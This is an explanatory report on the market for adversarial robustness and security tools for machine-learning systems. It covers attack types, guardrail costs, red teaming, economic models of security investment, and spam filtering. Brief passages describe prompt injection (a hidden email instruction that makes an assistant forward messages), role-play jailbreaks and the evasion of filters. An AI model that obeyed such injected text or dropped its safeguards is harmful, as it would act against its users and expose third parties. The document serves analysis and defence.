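# Economic demand for adversarial robustness and security tools for machine-learning systems

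## What is attacked, what is sold, and who buys it

Machine-learning systems are programs that learn rules from examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote. They filter email, compare faces with identity documents, answer customers' questions and carry out computer tasks for users. An adversarial attack is a deliberate attempt to make such a system misbehave, leak information or give up its abilities through its inputs, training data or outputs. Adversarial robustness is how well the system keeps working correctly under attack. AI developers, ordinary companies and governments spend money on robustness, including on the models themselves, on filters, and on people who attack the systems before real attackers do and report what they find.

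Spending on security tools for machine-learning systems is easily confused with two other kinds of security spending. Companies buy AI to defend ordinary software, for example to spot intruders on an office network, and security budgets often combine this with spending on securing AI itself. Companies also protect the servers that run AI from thieves with stolen passwords, which is conventional computer security.

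### Five kinds of attack

Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) catalogued attacks on machine-learning systems for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in *Adversarial Machine Learning*. In the oldest type, the attacker alters an input so that a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories, puts it in the wrong one. In one demonstration, a sign-recognition system misread road signs after researchers put black and white stickers on them.

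Poisoning happens while a model is still learning, and the attacker needs a way to put material into its training data. Microsoft's chatbot Tay, launched on Twitter in 2016, kept learning from the people who talked to it. Users taught it to post offensive messages, and Microsoft took it down in less than a day.

Large language models, the programs behind today's chatbots, brought two more kinds of attack. In one, prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in material that an AI system reads, so that it acts for the attacker instead of the user. For example, a stranger could send an email containing an instruction to forward certain messages to an outside address, and an AI assistant with access to the recipient's mailbox might read the email and forward them. The weakness is structural because a language model receives instructions and other material through the same channel, as text,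 and cannot reliably tell them apart.

A jailbreak is user input that gets a model to give help its developer has forbidden. A familiar version asks the model to play a character exempt from the rules. A universal jailbreak works on most forbidden requests in a domain, which makes it far more valuable than one that works once.

A distillation attack copies a model's abilities. A company sends a rival's chatbot many questions, records the answers, and trains its own model on them without permission. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) uses the older name "model stealing" for this kind of copying.

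An attack that works in a laboratory may not work against a given firm. Grosse and colleagues asked 271 people who build AI systems in industry what outsiders could access. Each of the six attacks they considered, including poisoning and model stealing, was possible in at least some cases. But academic research tended to assume that attackers had too much access, such as control over a large share of the training data or a very large number of queries, which firms often do not allow.

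### The products and their costs

Adversarial training protects a model by changing the model itself. Engineers generate attacks against the current version, add them to the training data with the correct answers, train again, and then look for attacks that beat the new version. Training on stronger attacks gives a more robust model. Vassilev and colleagues count it among the few defences of classifiers that have held up, but it usually lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs, and generating fresh attacks throughout training takes a lot of computing. For language models, the amount of computing depends heavily on the method. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) reports that simply adding attack examples to the training data took no more computing than ordinary fine-tuning (the further training that adapts a finished model). Two methods that search for new attacks at every step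 took about 5.5 times as much as the paper's own technique, which took somewhat more than ordinary fine-tuning.

Only someone who can retrain the model can use this approach, so most developers pay for it through computing and researchers' salaries, without a separate invoice.

Guardrails are easier to sell because they sit outside the model. A guardrail is a filter that checks the model's inputs, outputs or actions and blocks what looks dangerous. A stricter setting usually lets fewer attacks through but blocks more harmless requests. *Evaluating Prompt Injection Defenses for Educational LLM Tutors* (2026) reports that one guardrail, at a balanced setting, blocked every attack but also 16.22 per cent of harmless requests, and took about 1.5 seconds. At a permissive setting, the same guardrail missed only 2.44 per cent of attacks and raised no false alarms, but it still had the overhead of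 consulting a language model. A lightweight filter also raised no false alarms and answered in 2.5 milliseconds, but it missed 46.34 per cent of attacks. The permissive setting is a fairly good option for a school that can tolerate the wait, but not for one that needs instant replies.

Protection has greater drawbacks when an AI system acts in the world. In *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026), a test of AI systems that control robots, an unguarded agent completed 61.87 per cent of its safe tasks. With one guardrail checking its plans, the figure fell to 45.15 per cent, because the guardrail wrongly stopped more than a quarter of the safe tasks. Two other guardrails slowed the agent by factors of about 15 and 20. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 274 papers on AI agents and also found that stronger protection adds delay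 and uses more tokens, the units of text by which AI providers usually charge.

The extra computing and wrongful refusals can fall quickly when a developer has reason to work on them. Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers, guardrails against requests for help with weapons of mass destruction, added 23 per cent to computing and refused 0.38 per cent of ordinary traffic. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor that needs 3.5 per cent of the previous generation's extra computing and refuses 0.05 per cent. Most of the saving comes from a first check that needs very little computing because it reuses calculations the model has already made. It passes only about 5.5 per cent of traffic to a classifier that needs more. An outside seller would struggle to copy this, since the first check reads the model's internal state.

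Red teaming tests a system by attacking it to see where it fails, by hand or with automated tools. A buyer can run free software such as Garak or PyRIT, hire a specialist firm, or offer bounties to anyone who finds a weakness. The main cost is skilled people's time. Cunningham and colleagues report that about 1,700 hours of red teaming on their final system, close to a working year for one person, found one serious weakness.

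A test that finds no failures is weaker evidence of security than it looks. Participants in the company's bounty programme found no jailbreak that got an earlier version to answer all the target questions in full detail. Experts outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks, using automated tools and much effort. A test result shows only what certain people could do in a certain time, and it becomes less reliable as soon as the model changes or someone invents a new attack.

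### Buyers and sellers

The developer makes a model, and the deployer uses it in a product or business. For example, a bank that builds a customer-service assistant on another company's model is a deployer. Developers can buy or build all of these protections. A deployer usually can't access the model's internals, so it buys guardrails and tests or relies on whatever the developer included.

Governments deploy AI, fund research into its security and test other organisations' systems. IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, set up the TrojAI programme to detect models that someone has secretly tampered with, and NIST tested the resulting methods. The British and American government institutes that evaluate AI both tested versions of Anthropic's guardrails by attacking them.

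The sellers are start-ups devoted to AI security, established security firms that have added AI protection to their other products, and the AI developers themselves. Open-source tools compete with all of them and are free, though deployers still pay for the computers that run them and the staff who tune them. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten freely downloadable guardrail models, most of them from large companies such as Meta, Google, IBM and NVIDIA. Sales figures understate demand because they miss free software and the tools that developers build for their own use.

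### The economics of protection

Demand for AI protection is a derived demand, meaning it exists because people use AI, much as demand for car brakes exists because people drive. The elasticity of protection spending with respect to AI use is the percentage change in spending for each 1 per cent change in use. If companies use 10 per cent more AI and spend 20 per cent more on protecting it, the elasticity is 2. If they spend only 5 per cent more, it is 0.5, and protection spending is growing more slowly than AI use.

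Ross Anderson's *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001) gives a reason to expect security to fall behind at first. In many software markets, the first product to win a large following keeps it, so it is rational for vendors to ship early and fix security later.

How much protection is worth buying depends on the expected loss, which is the probability of a successful attack times the damage it does. If a shop's chatbot has a 5 per cent chance each year of an attack costing $200,000, the expected loss is $10,000 a year. A guardrail that halves the chance is worth at most $5,000 a year, minus the sales the shop loses when the guardrail turns honest customers away. Working out how far below that maximum a firm should stop requires a formal model. Attackers make a similar calculation. According to Grosse and colleagues, an attack goes ahead only if its benefit exceeds its cost, so an imperfect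 defence can still work if it raises the attacker's cost above the benefit.

The shop counts only its own losses. An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on someone other than the person who decides, and security has many. Anderson borrows an example from the economist Hal Varian, in which people might happily pay $100 for anti-virus software that protects their own computer but would hardly pay $1 to stop criminals using that computer to attack Amazon. *Information Security Economics*, a later survey by Anderson and Tyler Moore, likens an insecure computer on the internet to a coal fire, because other people bear part of the cost of each.

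AI attacks differ in whom they harm. A distillation attack harms the developer, who can do something about it. Prompt injection often harms the assistant's user, and affects the deployer only if the user complains, sues or leaves. A jailbreak gives the user what they asked for, and the victim may be a stranger who has never heard of the model.

Rules about who pays for fraud can change behaviour without any new technology. Anderson reports that when an American customer disputed a cash-machine withdrawal, the bank had to prove the customer wrong. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Banks in those countries grew careless and suffered epidemics of fraud. They also spent more on security than American banks did, so a large security budget is weak evidence of good protection.

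In a market with hidden quality, buyers cannot tell good products from bad, before or after buying. George Akerlof's classic account of the problem is about used cars, and Anderson applied it to security. Suppose 100 good cars worth $3,000 each and 100 bad ones worth $1,000 each are for sale, and only the sellers know which is which. A buyer who sees even odds of getting a good car will offer $2,000. No owner of a good car accepts that, so only bad cars remain on the market. Buyers notice, and the price drops to $1,000. No good cars are sold, even though there are people who would pay for them.

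Buyers of guardrails have trouble telling good products from bad ones. The best performer overall in Young's test classified 91.0 per cent of prompts from public collections correctly, but only 33.8 per cent of new ones. A buyer who relied on published benchmarks would have chosen it with confidence. Young suspects that the public prompts had leaked into its training data, which is plausible, though the new set had only 145 prompts and may have been harder. Even so, another guardrail's score fell by only 6.5 percentage points on the new prompts, so the products differ in a way that the usual scores do not show. Buyers do not learn much from using a guardrail either, because a year without incidents may mean that it worked or that nobody attacked.

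Akerlof assumes that sellers know the quality of what they sell, which may be false in security. Financial Cryptography's *Ruminations on the State of the Security Nation* (2010) raises this objection to Anderson, arguing that sellers are as ignorant as buyers and that security is therefore a "Market for Silver Bullets". If sellers do know, a warranty can separate good products from bad, because only the maker of a good one can afford to offer it. Otherwise a warranty is a gamble for everyone, and someone has to test the products to learn how good they are. The objection seems largely right for AI. Vassilev and colleagues note that most defences have no theoretical guarantee and that many looked strong until someone attacked them more carefully. One set of researchers broke 13 published defences of classifiers with adaptive attacks, which take account of the defence.

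Testing also raises the problem of who pays the tester. Under an early American scheme for evaluating secure computers, the government did the evaluations and relied on the results itself. Under the later international scheme, vendors chose and paid the laboratory, and Anderson argues that this led them to shop around for the easiest examiner. A company that hires its own red team and then publishes the result is in a similar position.

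### Four questions

Whether anyone pays for protection in a particular market depends on who bears the loss, what the attacker earns, and whether a buyer can judge the defence. If the loss falls on the party that could prevent it, that party tends to spend on protection without much prompting. Otherwise, it usually takes a law, a contract or a scandal. A successful spam campaign makes money, so spammers come back every day, while putting stickers on road signs to fool a classifier earns nothing and has mostly stayed in the laboratory. Anyone with an inbox can see whether a spam filter works, but a bank may run a guardrail for years without learning whether it would stop a determined attacker.

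Wider use of AI, a surge of investment, a serious incident or a new law can each raise spending on security tools for machine-learning systems. In recent years these have tended to occur together, so it is hard to tell from a rising total what caused the increase. Cases where only one of them changed provide more useful evidence.

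## How much protection a firm would buy

Protection is worth buying until another dollar of it saves less than a dollar of expected loss. Economists have built models to find that point. In the oldest model, the firm chooses only its security budget. In newer ones, it also chooses how much AI to use, or faces an attacker who reacts to its purchases.

### A security budget against a fixed threat

Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, built the model that most later work extends. They had ordinary computer security in mind, but the mathematics applies equally to an AI system. The firm chooses an amount z to minimise

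S(z, v) × L + z

L is the loss from a successful attack multiplied by the probability that anyone attacks. The vulnerability, v, is the probability that an attack succeeds if the firm spends nothing extra, and S(z, v) is that probability if it spends an extra z. Each dollar lowers S by less than the dollar before it, so the sum of spending and expected loss is smallest where one more dollar cuts the expected loss by one dollar.

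Calculating the best budget requires a formula for S. One formula Gordon and Loeb used is S = v/(az + 1), where a measures how well security spending works. Spending 1/a halves the risk. The best budget is z = (√(avL) − 1)/a.

Suppose that half of all attacks on an unprotected system succeed, that a success costs $1 million, and that the first $100,000 of protection halves the risk (a = 0.00001). The expected loss is $500,000, and the firm spends about $123,600 on protection, or 25 per cent of that loss. Attacks then succeed 22 per cent of the time, and the remaining expected loss is about $223,600. Another $100,000 of protection would save only $69,100, so the firm buys no more.

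Under this formula, a firm buys no protection unless its expected loss exceeds the price of halving the risk. If that price is $100,000, the shop whose chatbot has an expected loss of $10,000 a year buys none. If it is $2,500, the shop buys exactly enough to halve its risk, which is worth $5,000 to it.

Just above the threshold, spending grows proportionally faster than the expected loss (an elasticity above 1), and at larger losses it grows more slowly (an elasticity below 1). With a still at 0.00001, an expected loss of $200,000 justifies spending $41,400, a loss of $400,000 justifies $100,000, and a loss of $1 million justifies $216,200. Spending in a young market can therefore grow faster than the risk, even if no firm spends more than is justified.

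The threshold also affects who should buy protection. A thousand shops with expected losses of $10,000 each will buy nothing if halving the risk costs each of them $100,000. If one developer supplied the model to all of them, bore their losses, and could protect them all with the same work, it would face an expected loss of $10 million and would spend $900,000 to remove 90 per cent of the risk. In practice the developer seldom bears the shops' losses, so it may never buy this protection, even though the purchase would prevent expected losses of ten times its cost. Gordon and Loeb list a single investment that protects several assets among the cases they did not model.

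### The 37 per cent rule and its exceptions

The other formula that Gordon and Loeb studied is S = v^(az + 1). In the same example, the first $100,000 now squares the probability of a successful attack, which lowers a probability of 0.5 to 0.25 but a probability of 0.9 only to 0.81. A firm with v = 0.5 and a $1 million loss spends about $179,300, or 36 per cent of its expected loss. A firm with v = 0.9 and the same loss spends nothing, because $100,000 of protection would save only $90,000, whereas under the earlier formula it would have spent $200,000.

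The most vulnerable systems may be the worst ones to spend security money on, if small improvements barely help them. This seems plausible for some language models, where blocking one phrasing of an attack leaves hundreds of others. It gives a firm a reason to keep a very exposed system away from anything valuable instead of trying to protect it.

In both families of formulas, the best budget never exceeds 1/e, or about 37 per cent, of the expected loss. The general condition behind this rule is that each extra dollar removes no larger a percentage of the remaining risk than the dollar before it. According to Ebel and Mitra (2023), in *Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity and their Optimal Investment Decisions*, the mathematicians Baryshnikov and Lelarge found this condition independently. Lelarge analyses the firm's problem in *Coordination in Network Security Games* (2012).

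Suppose a firm spends z dollars on protection, and the last dollar worth spending removes a fraction k of the remaining expected loss. That dollar saves exactly one dollar, so the remaining loss is 1/k. Each earlier dollar removed at least as large a fraction, so the original expected loss was at least e^(kz)/k. Spending as a share of the original loss is therefore at most kz × e^(−kz), which reaches its maximum of 1/e when kz = 1.

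The rule fails when protection can't be bought in small amounts. Suppose that a $300,000 system cuts the probability of a successful attack from 50 per cent to 5 per cent, that anything cheaper does nothing, and that a successful attack costs $1 million. The system saves $450,000 in expected losses, so the firm should buy it, even though it costs 60 per cent of the firm's original expected loss. Gordon and Loeb acknowledged that fixed costs raise the share worth spending, and asked whether the limit might still hold for every smooth formula that met their assumptions. Willemson answered no in *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, with an example in which the firm needs to spend up to 50 per cent. In *Investing in Cybersecurity*, a later article, the model's creators accept that the rule does not always hold.

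Spending on AI protection often achieves little until it reaches a certain level. A red-team exercise has a minimum useful size, and a guardrail on the chat window does little good if an attacker can use an unguarded document upload. The 37 per cent figure is therefore better treated as a warning against spending close to the full expected loss than as a budget.

Wrongful refusals and hidden quality both reduce what a firm would spend on AI protection. Under the formula, if every dollar spent on a guardrail also costs the firm 50 cents in sales lost to wrongful refusals, the $123,600 budget falls to about $82,600. If the firm instead thinks there is an even chance that the product does nothing, the budget falls by more than half, to about $58,100. If it thinks the chance is 80 per cent, it buys nothing, even though a working product would be a bargain. Doubt about quality can therefore keep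 sales low even in a market with large losses.

Gordon and Loeb also assumed a firm that cares only about average outcomes, and they excluded catastrophic losses, for which that assumption is unrealistic. Their model is therefore of little use for deciding how much a developer should spend to stop its AI model from helping someone build a weapon of mass destruction.

Gordon and Loeb also fixed the threat in advance, and their model covers a single period. *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* (Callegaro, Fontana and colleagues, 2025) relaxes both assumptions. In this version, each attack makes another more likely for a while, as happens when criminals learn of a new weakness, so the firm can raise its spending after an attack, even a failed one. Protection also loses value as technology advances, so the firm has to keep buying to maintain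 the same level. If attacks on AI systems also come in bursts, a jump in purchases after a well-publicised incident may be a sensible response to new information.

### When the firm also chooses how much AI to use

In Gordon and Loeb's model, the firm doesn't choose its exposure, but a company adopting AI does when it decides how many systems to connect and how much authority to give them. *The Security Cost of Intelligence* (Choi, 2026) models a firm that decides on deployment and defence together.

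Choi writes α for deployment, meaning how widely the firm uses AI, and d for spending on defence. Three things are outside the firm's control in the short run. They are the capability of the AI (θ), the severity of the loss if someone breaks in (λ), and the firm's readiness to use AI well (μ), which covers things like staff training and standardised procedures. The firm's profit is

(θ + μ)α − α²/2 − [α/(α + d)] × λαθ − d

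The first two terms are the benefit of AI minus integration costs, which grow with the square of deployment. The fraction α/(α + d) is the probability of a break-in, which rises with deployment and falls with defence. The damage from a break-in is λαθ, so it grows with how widely the firm uses AI and how capable the AI is.

For any level of deployment, the firm adds defence until the last unit prevents exactly one unit of expected loss. This happens at d = α(√(λθ) − 1), provided λθ is greater than 1. Otherwise defence never pays for itself and the firm buys none. Each unit of deployment then costs √(λθ) in losses that the firm cannot profitably prevent and √(λθ) − 1 in defence. Subtracting both from the benefit θ + μ, and allowing for integration costs, gives the best deployment:

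α = θ + μ + 1 − 2√(λθ)

The quantities are index numbers, not dollars, so only the comparisons between them mean anything.

| Capability θ | Readiness μ | Loss severity λ | Deployment α | Defence d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 2.17 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 4.5 | 3 | 2 | 2.50 | 5.00 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | 3.17 | 1.31 |
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 1.10 | 1.60 |

Doubling capability from 1 to 2 reduces deployment by about 8 per cent and more than doubles spending on defence. Choi calls the fall in deployment a paradox, since better tools normally get more use. Deployment falls because the extra security burden outweighs the extra productivity. This happens only if λ is above 1, and it reverses once θ passes λ. As capability rises from 2 to 4.5, deployment increases by 25 per cent and spending on defence by 150 per cent.

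Raising readiness, μ, from 3 to 4 increases both deployment and defence by 50 per cent, because the firm uses more of the same AI and protects each unit as before. The elasticity of protection spending with respect to deployment is 1 in this case but much higher when capability drives the growth, so two firms could expand their use of AI equally and need very different security budgets.

Total spending on defence can fall as the potential loss becomes more severe. It rises from 1.31 to 2.00 as the severity λ goes from 1 to 2, then falls to 1.60 at λ = 3. The firm then spends more on each unit of AI, but it uses so little AI that the total shrinks. A hospital's small AI security budget may therefore reflect caution about deploying AI rather than carelessness about security.

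The firm may also refuse to upgrade. With μ = 3 and λ = 2, a firm using AI of capability 1 loses value by moving to capability 2, and would need a capability of about 3.3 to gain from the change. Choi treats this firm in isolation and notes that competition could push it to upgrade anyway.

All of this assumes that more capable systems get wider access to the firm's data and tools, and can therefore do more damage if an attacker takes control. Choi cites as support a Cloud Security Alliance survey in which 74 per cent of organisations gave AI agents more privileges than they needed, but acknowledges that the survey does not show that access grows with capability.

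If a firm gives every system only the access its task requires, the damage no longer depends on θ. Raising capability from 1 to 2 in the table's first row would then raise deployment from 2.17 to 3.17 and defence from 0.90 to only 1.31. A firm that restricts its agents tightly therefore needs to spend less on guardrails and red teaming. The assumption suits prompt injection, where the harm depends on what the assistant can reach, but not jailbreaks, where the harm comes from what the model knows.

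The firm in Choi's model, like the real firms, ignores losses that fall on others. If each break-in also does half as much damage to outsiders as to the firm, a planner who counted everyone's losses would treat λ = 2 as λ = 3. For the firm in the second row, the planner would choose deployment of 1.10 and defence of 1.60, while the firm chooses 2.00 of each. A regulator who could only limit deployment would set the limit at 1.00, and the firm would then cut its defence to 1.00 as well. Choi therefore favours rules that limit the damage from a break-in, such as separating data and restricting access, over caps on the use of AI.

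The attacker in this model never adjusts. Choi says that the range in which better AI reduces deployment could widen if attackers also grew more capable.

### When the attacker reacts

In the short article *Risk Matters*, Gordon (2025), one of the creators of the 2002 model, argues that AI has made the interaction between attackers and defenders more automated and adaptive, which makes game theory more important. Such games are usually Stackelberg games, in which the defender moves first and the attacker sees the defence before deciding how hard to try.

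*Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (Majumdar and Chavan, 2026) describes a race between a defender and an attacker to find a weakness in an AI system. The defender's testing finds weaknesses at a rate m. The attacker pays c per unit of search effort, and each unit adds r to its rate of discovery. The attacker profits only by finding a weakness first, and then gains V per unit of time until the defender repairs the system. Repairs happen at a rate q, so on average a break-in lasts 1/q and is worth V/q to the attacker.

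The attacker's first unit of effort adds about r/m to the chance of winning. If that chance times the prize is worth no more than c, the attacker never starts. Rearranged, the condition for deterrence is

m × q ≥ V × r / c

Because the effects of testing and repair multiply, a defender can deter attackers by finding weaknesses early, fixing break-ins quickly, or doing some of both.

In this example, the repair rate is 0.5, search productivity is 0.02 and the search cost is 1. During a break-in, the attacker gains 100 per unit of time and the defender loses 200. Break-ins last 2 units of time on average, so each is worth 200 to the attacker and costs the defender 400. The defender's existing testing gives m = 1, so the attacker spends 50 on search and wins the race half the time. Deterrence requires m = 4.

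Extra testing initially reduces the expected loss at a rate of 100 per unit of m, and this rate falls to 50 by the time m reaches 4. If a unit of testing costs 100 or more, the defender buys no extra testing. If it costs between 50 and 100, the defender buys some, and the attacks continue but succeed less often. If it costs 50 or less, the defender buys enough to make the attacker give up.

If a better tool doubles the attacker's search productivity, deterrence requires m = 8, and the two cost thresholds fall from 100 and 50 to about 71 and 25.

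| Cost of a unit of testing | Extra spending before | Break-in probability before | Extra spending after | Break-in probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 75 | 0% | 175 | 0% |
| 40 | 120 | 0% | 85 | 38% |
| 80 | 45 | 38% | 0 | 65% |
| 110 | 0 | 50% | 0 | 65% |

When an attacker finds weaknesses almost twice as fast with about the same effort, a defender who pays 25 per unit of testing more than doubles its spending and stays safe. A defender who pays 80 stops buying altogether, just as attacks become more likely to succeed, because a little more testing now changes the odds of the race by less and is no longer worth the price. The second defender's lower spending could be mistaken for a sign that the threat had receded.

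Repair becomes more attractive in the same circumstances. At the starting point, an additional unit of repair speed is worth 600 under the formulas before the change and about 659 after it. In one of Majumdar and Chavan's numerical experiments, with the cost of attacks at its lowest, the best plan puts all the extra money into repair. The defender's total cost is then 4.10, compared with 6.57 for a defender who can only buy testing. For AI systems, the result supports spending on monitoring, quick updates to guardrails and the ability to cut off an attacker's access, as well as on tests before release.

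The cost of useful testing depends heavily on how far each repair generalises, and the same paper includes a way to calculate the effect. Suppose 1,000 attacks work and each test finds one of them at random. If a repair stops only the attack that was found, stopping all 1,000 takes about 7,500 tests on average. If the attacks fall into ten equal families and a repair stops a whole family, it takes about 29. A seller whose repairs cover whole families can therefore charge far more per test than one whose repairs each stop a single attack.

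Even then, the protection may be temporary. If models accept ever longer inputs, new attacks keep becoming possible. Majumdar and Chavan show that a defender may then eventually stop each attack without ever reaching a point where all of them are stopped. The result also requires that later updates never undo earlier repairs, which developers can't count on when they retrain a model.

The spending model simplifies by treating automated testing and human red teaming as interchangeable, which looks wrong for AI because people and tools tend to find different weaknesses. Under this assumption, the defender buys only whichever is cheaper per unit of discovery, so falling prices for automated tools would end demand for human red teams. The paper's separate analysis of testing allows for these differences between people and tools.

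In Ebel and Mitra's game, which has no race, the attacker makes repeated attempts, each with the same independent chance of success, and stops when another attempt is not worth its cost. Repeated attempts make an imperfect defence considerably weaker. In one of their numerical examples, a success is worth $100,000 to the attacker and costs the defender the same, an attempt costs $10,000, and S follows the second Gordon and Loeb formula with a = 0.0001. If each attempt has a 50 per cent chance of success, the attacker will make about three attempts and breach the system 86 per cent of the time.

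The attacker gives up only when the chance of success per attempt drops below about 9.5 per cent. Lowering it that far costs the defender about $23,900, which Ebel and Mitra call the price of deterrence. Gordon and Loeb's model, which assumes a single attack, gives about $17,900. The gap widens for more vulnerable systems. When each attempt has a 79 per cent chance of success, the defender spends about $89,800, compared with $26,400 in Gordon and Loeb's model and far more than the 37 per cent rule allows.

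At 80 per cent the defender's spending drops to zero, because deterrence would cost $95,400 and spending nothing costs $93,800 on average. In this example the best choice is always full deterrence or no spending, though Ebel and Mitra show that partial protection can be best under other formulas. A strategic attacker usually leads a defender to spend more, but can also lead it to spend nothing.

Some of the increase comes from repetition rather than strategy. Gordon and Loeb's firm faces one attack, while Ebel and Mitra's faces as many as the attacker chooses to make. Repetition is the more realistic assumption for a chatbot that anyone can query. It also sets a high standard for guardrails. One guardrail for school tutors missed 2.44 per cent of attacks at its permissive setting. If attempts were independent, that would deter only attackers who gain less than about 40 times the cost of an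 attempt, which may be a few cents for a chatbot. Real attempts are not fully independent, because a filter that has blocked one message will probably block a near copy. Developers can also make attempts more expensive by closing the accounts of people who keep trying.

*The Adversarial Discount* (Bono, 2026) adds that an attacker can spend money to make a particular defence less effective. The model describes security in general, with both sides using AI, but the mechanism also applies to guardrails. The more a defender relies on a tool, the more an attacker gains by learning to evade it. Part of the defender's spending is therefore wasted, and that share grows as the attacker invests more. A widely used guardrail may lose the most effectiveness, since one evasion technique works against all its customers.

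Bono's remedy is to combine warning signs from different systems. If what a defender learns on one system does not help on the others, a defender who splits its attention over ten systems is at ten times the disadvantage of a defender with one. If a tenth of the information carries over, the disadvantage falls to about five times, and if all of it does, the disadvantage disappears. The strongest version would pool information from many firms, but each firm would get only a small part of the benefit of what it contributed, so firms are likely to share too little.

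Bono reaches the opposite conclusion about private protection. When attackers choose among targets, a firm that protects itself diverts them to others, so firms may collectively spend too much on outdoing one another. Bono argues this without deriving it from the model. It conflicts with the usual view that firms underinvest because they ignore harm to others. Which view is right depends on the attack. Fraudsters who find one bank's assistant hard to manipulate can try another bank, so some of the first bank's spending only moves the fraud. But an attacker who takes over an assistant and uses it to send malicious messages harms the people who receive them, so protecting the assistant benefits them too.

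### What the models imply for real spending

Whether spending on protection should keep pace with AI use depends on the model and the company's circumstances. In Choi's model, defence should rise in proportion to AI use if companies use more AI because they have become better at using it, but much faster if they use more because the AI has become more capable and they have given it more access. Under Gordon and Loeb's simpler formula, companies that are new to buying protection should increase their budgets faster than those that have bought it for years.

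A surge of investment in AI developers makes models more capable, which raises the need for defence in Choi's model and may reduce deployment where losses are severe. Investment in security start-ups should make protection cheaper or better. Under Gordon and Loeb's simpler formula, if the price of halving the risk falls from $100,000 to $50,000, a firm with an expected loss of $500,000 cuts its budget from $123,600 to $108,100. A firm with an expected loss of $75,000, which used to buy nothing, spends about $11,200. Total sales could therefore rise while existing customers pay less.

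Cheaper attacks lead firms to spend more on protection where it is cheap and effective, and less where it is expensive. Ebel and Mitra's game gives the same pattern as Majumdar and Chavan's. In their example, if each attempt starts with a 50 per cent chance of success, halving the cost of an attempt raises the defender's spending from $23,900 to $33,600. If the starting chance is 77 per cent, spending falls from about $80,000 to zero.

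None of these papers tests its model against data on what firms spend to protect AI systems. The closest thing to a test is a study of ordinary computer security in Japanese municipalities, which found significant correlations between their vulnerabilities and their security investment. An earlier version of Ebel and Mitra's paper, *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022), mentions this study. Choi proposes comparing industries to see whether better AI increases deployment less where break-ins cost more, but notes that no existing dataset records how much authority firms give to AI systems of different capability. Choi's industry figures, which scale λ to the average cost of a data breach, are only illustrative.

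Majumdar and Chavan also chose their numbers for illustration. Researchers have measured what some jailbreaks and prompt injections cost to develop, but neither game uses those measurements. The defender's numbers are harder to get. Callegaro and colleagues point to a shortage of public data on losses from cyberattacks. To use any of these formulas, a firm would also need to know how much a given purchase reduces its risk, which buyers of guardrails usually cannot find out.

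## Spam filters

Spam grew from about 10 per cent of all email in 1998 to as much as 80 per cent by 2007. Mail providers responded with filters that learn from examples. Because spammers could make money every day by getting past these filters, spam filtering became the first case of a learned classifier under constant commercial attack. It is also one of the few cases where researchers have measured the attackers' earnings.

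### A filter that has to keep learning

The earliest learned filters counted how often each word appeared in messages that people had marked as spam and in messages they had marked as good. Suppose "free" is ten times as common in spam as in good mail, and "money" is eight times as common. The filter multiplies these ratios, so a message containing both words has odds of 80 to 1 of being spam, if it was equally likely to be spam or good before the filter read it. A filter set to block anything above 50 to 1 stops the message. If the spammer adds "meeting", a word five times as common in good mail as in spam, the odds fall to 16 to 1 and the message gets through.

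Microsoft's first filter learned from mail that 20 users had sorted by hand, and its engineers left it unchanged for many months. This worked until filters became common and spammers began to study them. Spammers then dropped the obvious words or split them with invisible formatting code, so that "free" looked normal to the reader but reached the filter in fragments. Conversable Economist's *The Economics of Spam* (2012), a blog post by the managing editor of an economics journal, describes spellings such as "VIagrA" and many web addresses that led to the same sales page.

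Spammers kept the tricks that were harder to detect. In 2003, 5 per cent of the spam sent to Hotmail, Microsoft's mail service, disguised letters as numerical codes. That was easy to detect, and by 2004 the trick had disappeared. Breaking up words was harder to detect, and the share of spam that used this trick rose from 7 to 15 per cent over the same period.

Some spammers attacked the filters' training data, which is called a poisoning attack. Yahoo's filter learned partly from users who marked messages as "spam" or "not spam". Over four months of 2009, 63 per cent of the "not spam" votes came from users who had never marked anything as spam, which suggests that spammers were voting for their own messages.

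Providers therefore had to keep paying to retrain their filters. By 2007, Hotmail was asking more than 100,000 volunteers a day to label a message, and engineers could train a new filter on a million messages in about an hour. Filters trained on recent spam did much better than filters trained on mail a few weeks older. Spammers effectively countered some techniques within a week of release, even though those techniques had worked well on stored mail. It is less clear that spam became harder to filter over the years, since spammers may have rotated through the same tricks.

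*A Learning-Based Approach to Reactive Security* (Barth, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2009) proves that reacting to each attack after it happens can be an effective defence. In its model, the defender has a fixed budget and initially does not know the system's weaknesses. After each attack, the defender moves some of the budget towards the route the attacker used. Over enough rounds, the attacker's payoff per dollar spent comes arbitrarily close to what it would be against the best fixed defence chosen with full knowledge of the system.

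The proof assumes that no single attack is catastrophic, that the defender can move its budget around without penalty, and that the defender sees the attacks. Spam filtering fits these assumptions well because a missed message wastes a few seconds of the reader's time, retraining is quick, and the defender learns of attacks from user complaints.

### What one campaign earned

*Spamalytics* (Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues, 2008) measured the spammer's side of the business from inside Storm, a network of hijacked computers that sent spam. Storm's owners sent instructions to these computers through relays. The researchers ran eight of the relays and changed the links in the outgoing spam, so that anyone who clicked on an online pharmacy's advertisement reached a harmless copy of its site. The copy recorded what visitors tried to buy and showed an error page when they went to pay.

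| Stage of the pharmacy campaign, 26 days in 2008 | Number | Share of messages sent |
|---|---|---|
| Messages sent | 347,590,389 | 100% |
| Accepted by the recipient's mail server (estimate) | 82,700,000 | 23.8% |
| Visits to the site | 10,522 | 0.003% |
| Attempted purchases | 28 | 0.000008% |

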